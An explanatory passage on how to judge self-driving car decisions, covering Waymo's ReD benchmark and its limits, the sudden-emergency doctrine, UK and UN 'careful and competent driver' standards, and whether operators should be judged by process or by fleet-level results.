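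The newer model can't settle the question yet. Waymo (2026) says that ReD can represent a driver who slows down in advance to avoid a conflict. But all three published tests began with another vehicle doing something dangerous. A child running out from behind an SUV is hidden at first and then crosses in front of the car. Schumann and colleagues write that the model still needs other visual cues to detect someone crossing, and a fuller way of reasoning about people hidden behind obstacles.

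Waymo also has a commercial interest in the benchmark. Four of the paper's seven authors work for Waymo, and the company uses the model to judge its own cars. Arkady Zgonnikov, one of the TU Delft authors, said in IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human* (2026) that the model could help regulators set measurable requirements for manufacturers. The published method and research code let outsiders look for bias in the model, but they would also need the measurements and settings Waymo used to check the Santa Monica claim. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, has called on the company to release its video of the collision.

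### Legal yardsticks

Under the sudden-emergency doctrine, American courts compare someone who faced an unexpected emergency with a reasonable person in the same emergency, rather than with someone who had time to think. English judges describe such decisions as made in the "agony of the moment".

In a 1941 New York case, an armed robber got into a taxi and ordered the driver to go. The driver braked sharply and jumped out, and the taxi rolled on and hit a mother and her two children. The court found that the driver had not been negligent, although a calmer person might have stopped the taxi properly. Some states no longer give juries a separate instruction about emergencies, because the ordinary test of reasonable care already takes the circumstances into account.

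The sudden emergency doctrine doesn't protect people whose own carelessness created the emergency. A person who drove too fast past a school, for example, couldn't escape blame by proving that they had braked quickly. Koopman's objection to Waymo is based on the same principle.

The excuse also doesn't fit software well. It exists because people panic and have no time to consider alternatives. A car's computer doesn't panic, and its designers may have had years to consider children running out from behind parked cars. The designers can still fairly say that they couldn't foresee every situation, but that is a claim about their testing and design, which investigators have time to examine.

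Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase resembles the existing test for careless driving, an offence a person commits by driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. UN Regulation 157 uses almost the same words, but applies them before a car goes on sale.

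A court can judge whether a driver should have slowed near a school with the help of witnesses who describe the scene, but a regulator testing thousands of simulated situations needs a computer program that decides what careful driving means in each one. The two simulated drivers in the UN rules have serious limitations. They can only brake, and they give different answers to the same near-crashes. They also cover only a few kinds of conflict, so passing those tests is little evidence of how a car would behave near a school.

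### Information or results?

The usual argument for judging a decision by the information and procedure available at the time is that an operator can't control anything else. Punishing bad luck also teaches operators to choose the action that is easiest to defend and to stop reporting mistakes. To address this, the US aviation system generally protects pilots from penalties if they report an unintentional violation within ten days. The protection doesn't apply if the violation involved an accident, so the outcome still matters to some extent.

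There is also a good case for judging operators by results. Outsiders can count crashes, but they often can't tell what an operator knew or how carefully a company weighed the risks. A bad result is then legitimate evidence about the decision, unlike in Baron and Hershey's experiments, where the judges had all the relevant facts. A company may also have written the procedure, chosen the training and decided what information the operator would see. If it only has to show that everyone followed the procedure, it has little reason to improve a bad one.

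Whether to judge a choice by its results or by what the operator knew and did can depend on the number of emergencies. A single emergency is little evidence of a captain's policy, so investigators should look mainly at what the captain knew and did. If a company's fleet of cars meets 1,000 emergencies, however, the failure rates used earlier imply about 50 failures, give or take 14, under a prudent policy and about 200 under a reckless one. Luck can't plausibly explain that difference, so it is fair to hold the company to its results, provided that the emergencies were similar.

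Under a 2018 British law, if an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the people injured. Victims don't have to prove first that the manufacturer made a bad decision. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

A dangerous rule for a rare situation may hardly affect a fleet's overall results. A car that pulls over after every collision could have a good record for millions of miles before someone is trapped underneath. Investigators would find that fault by examining the decision to pull over, without waiting for an injury.
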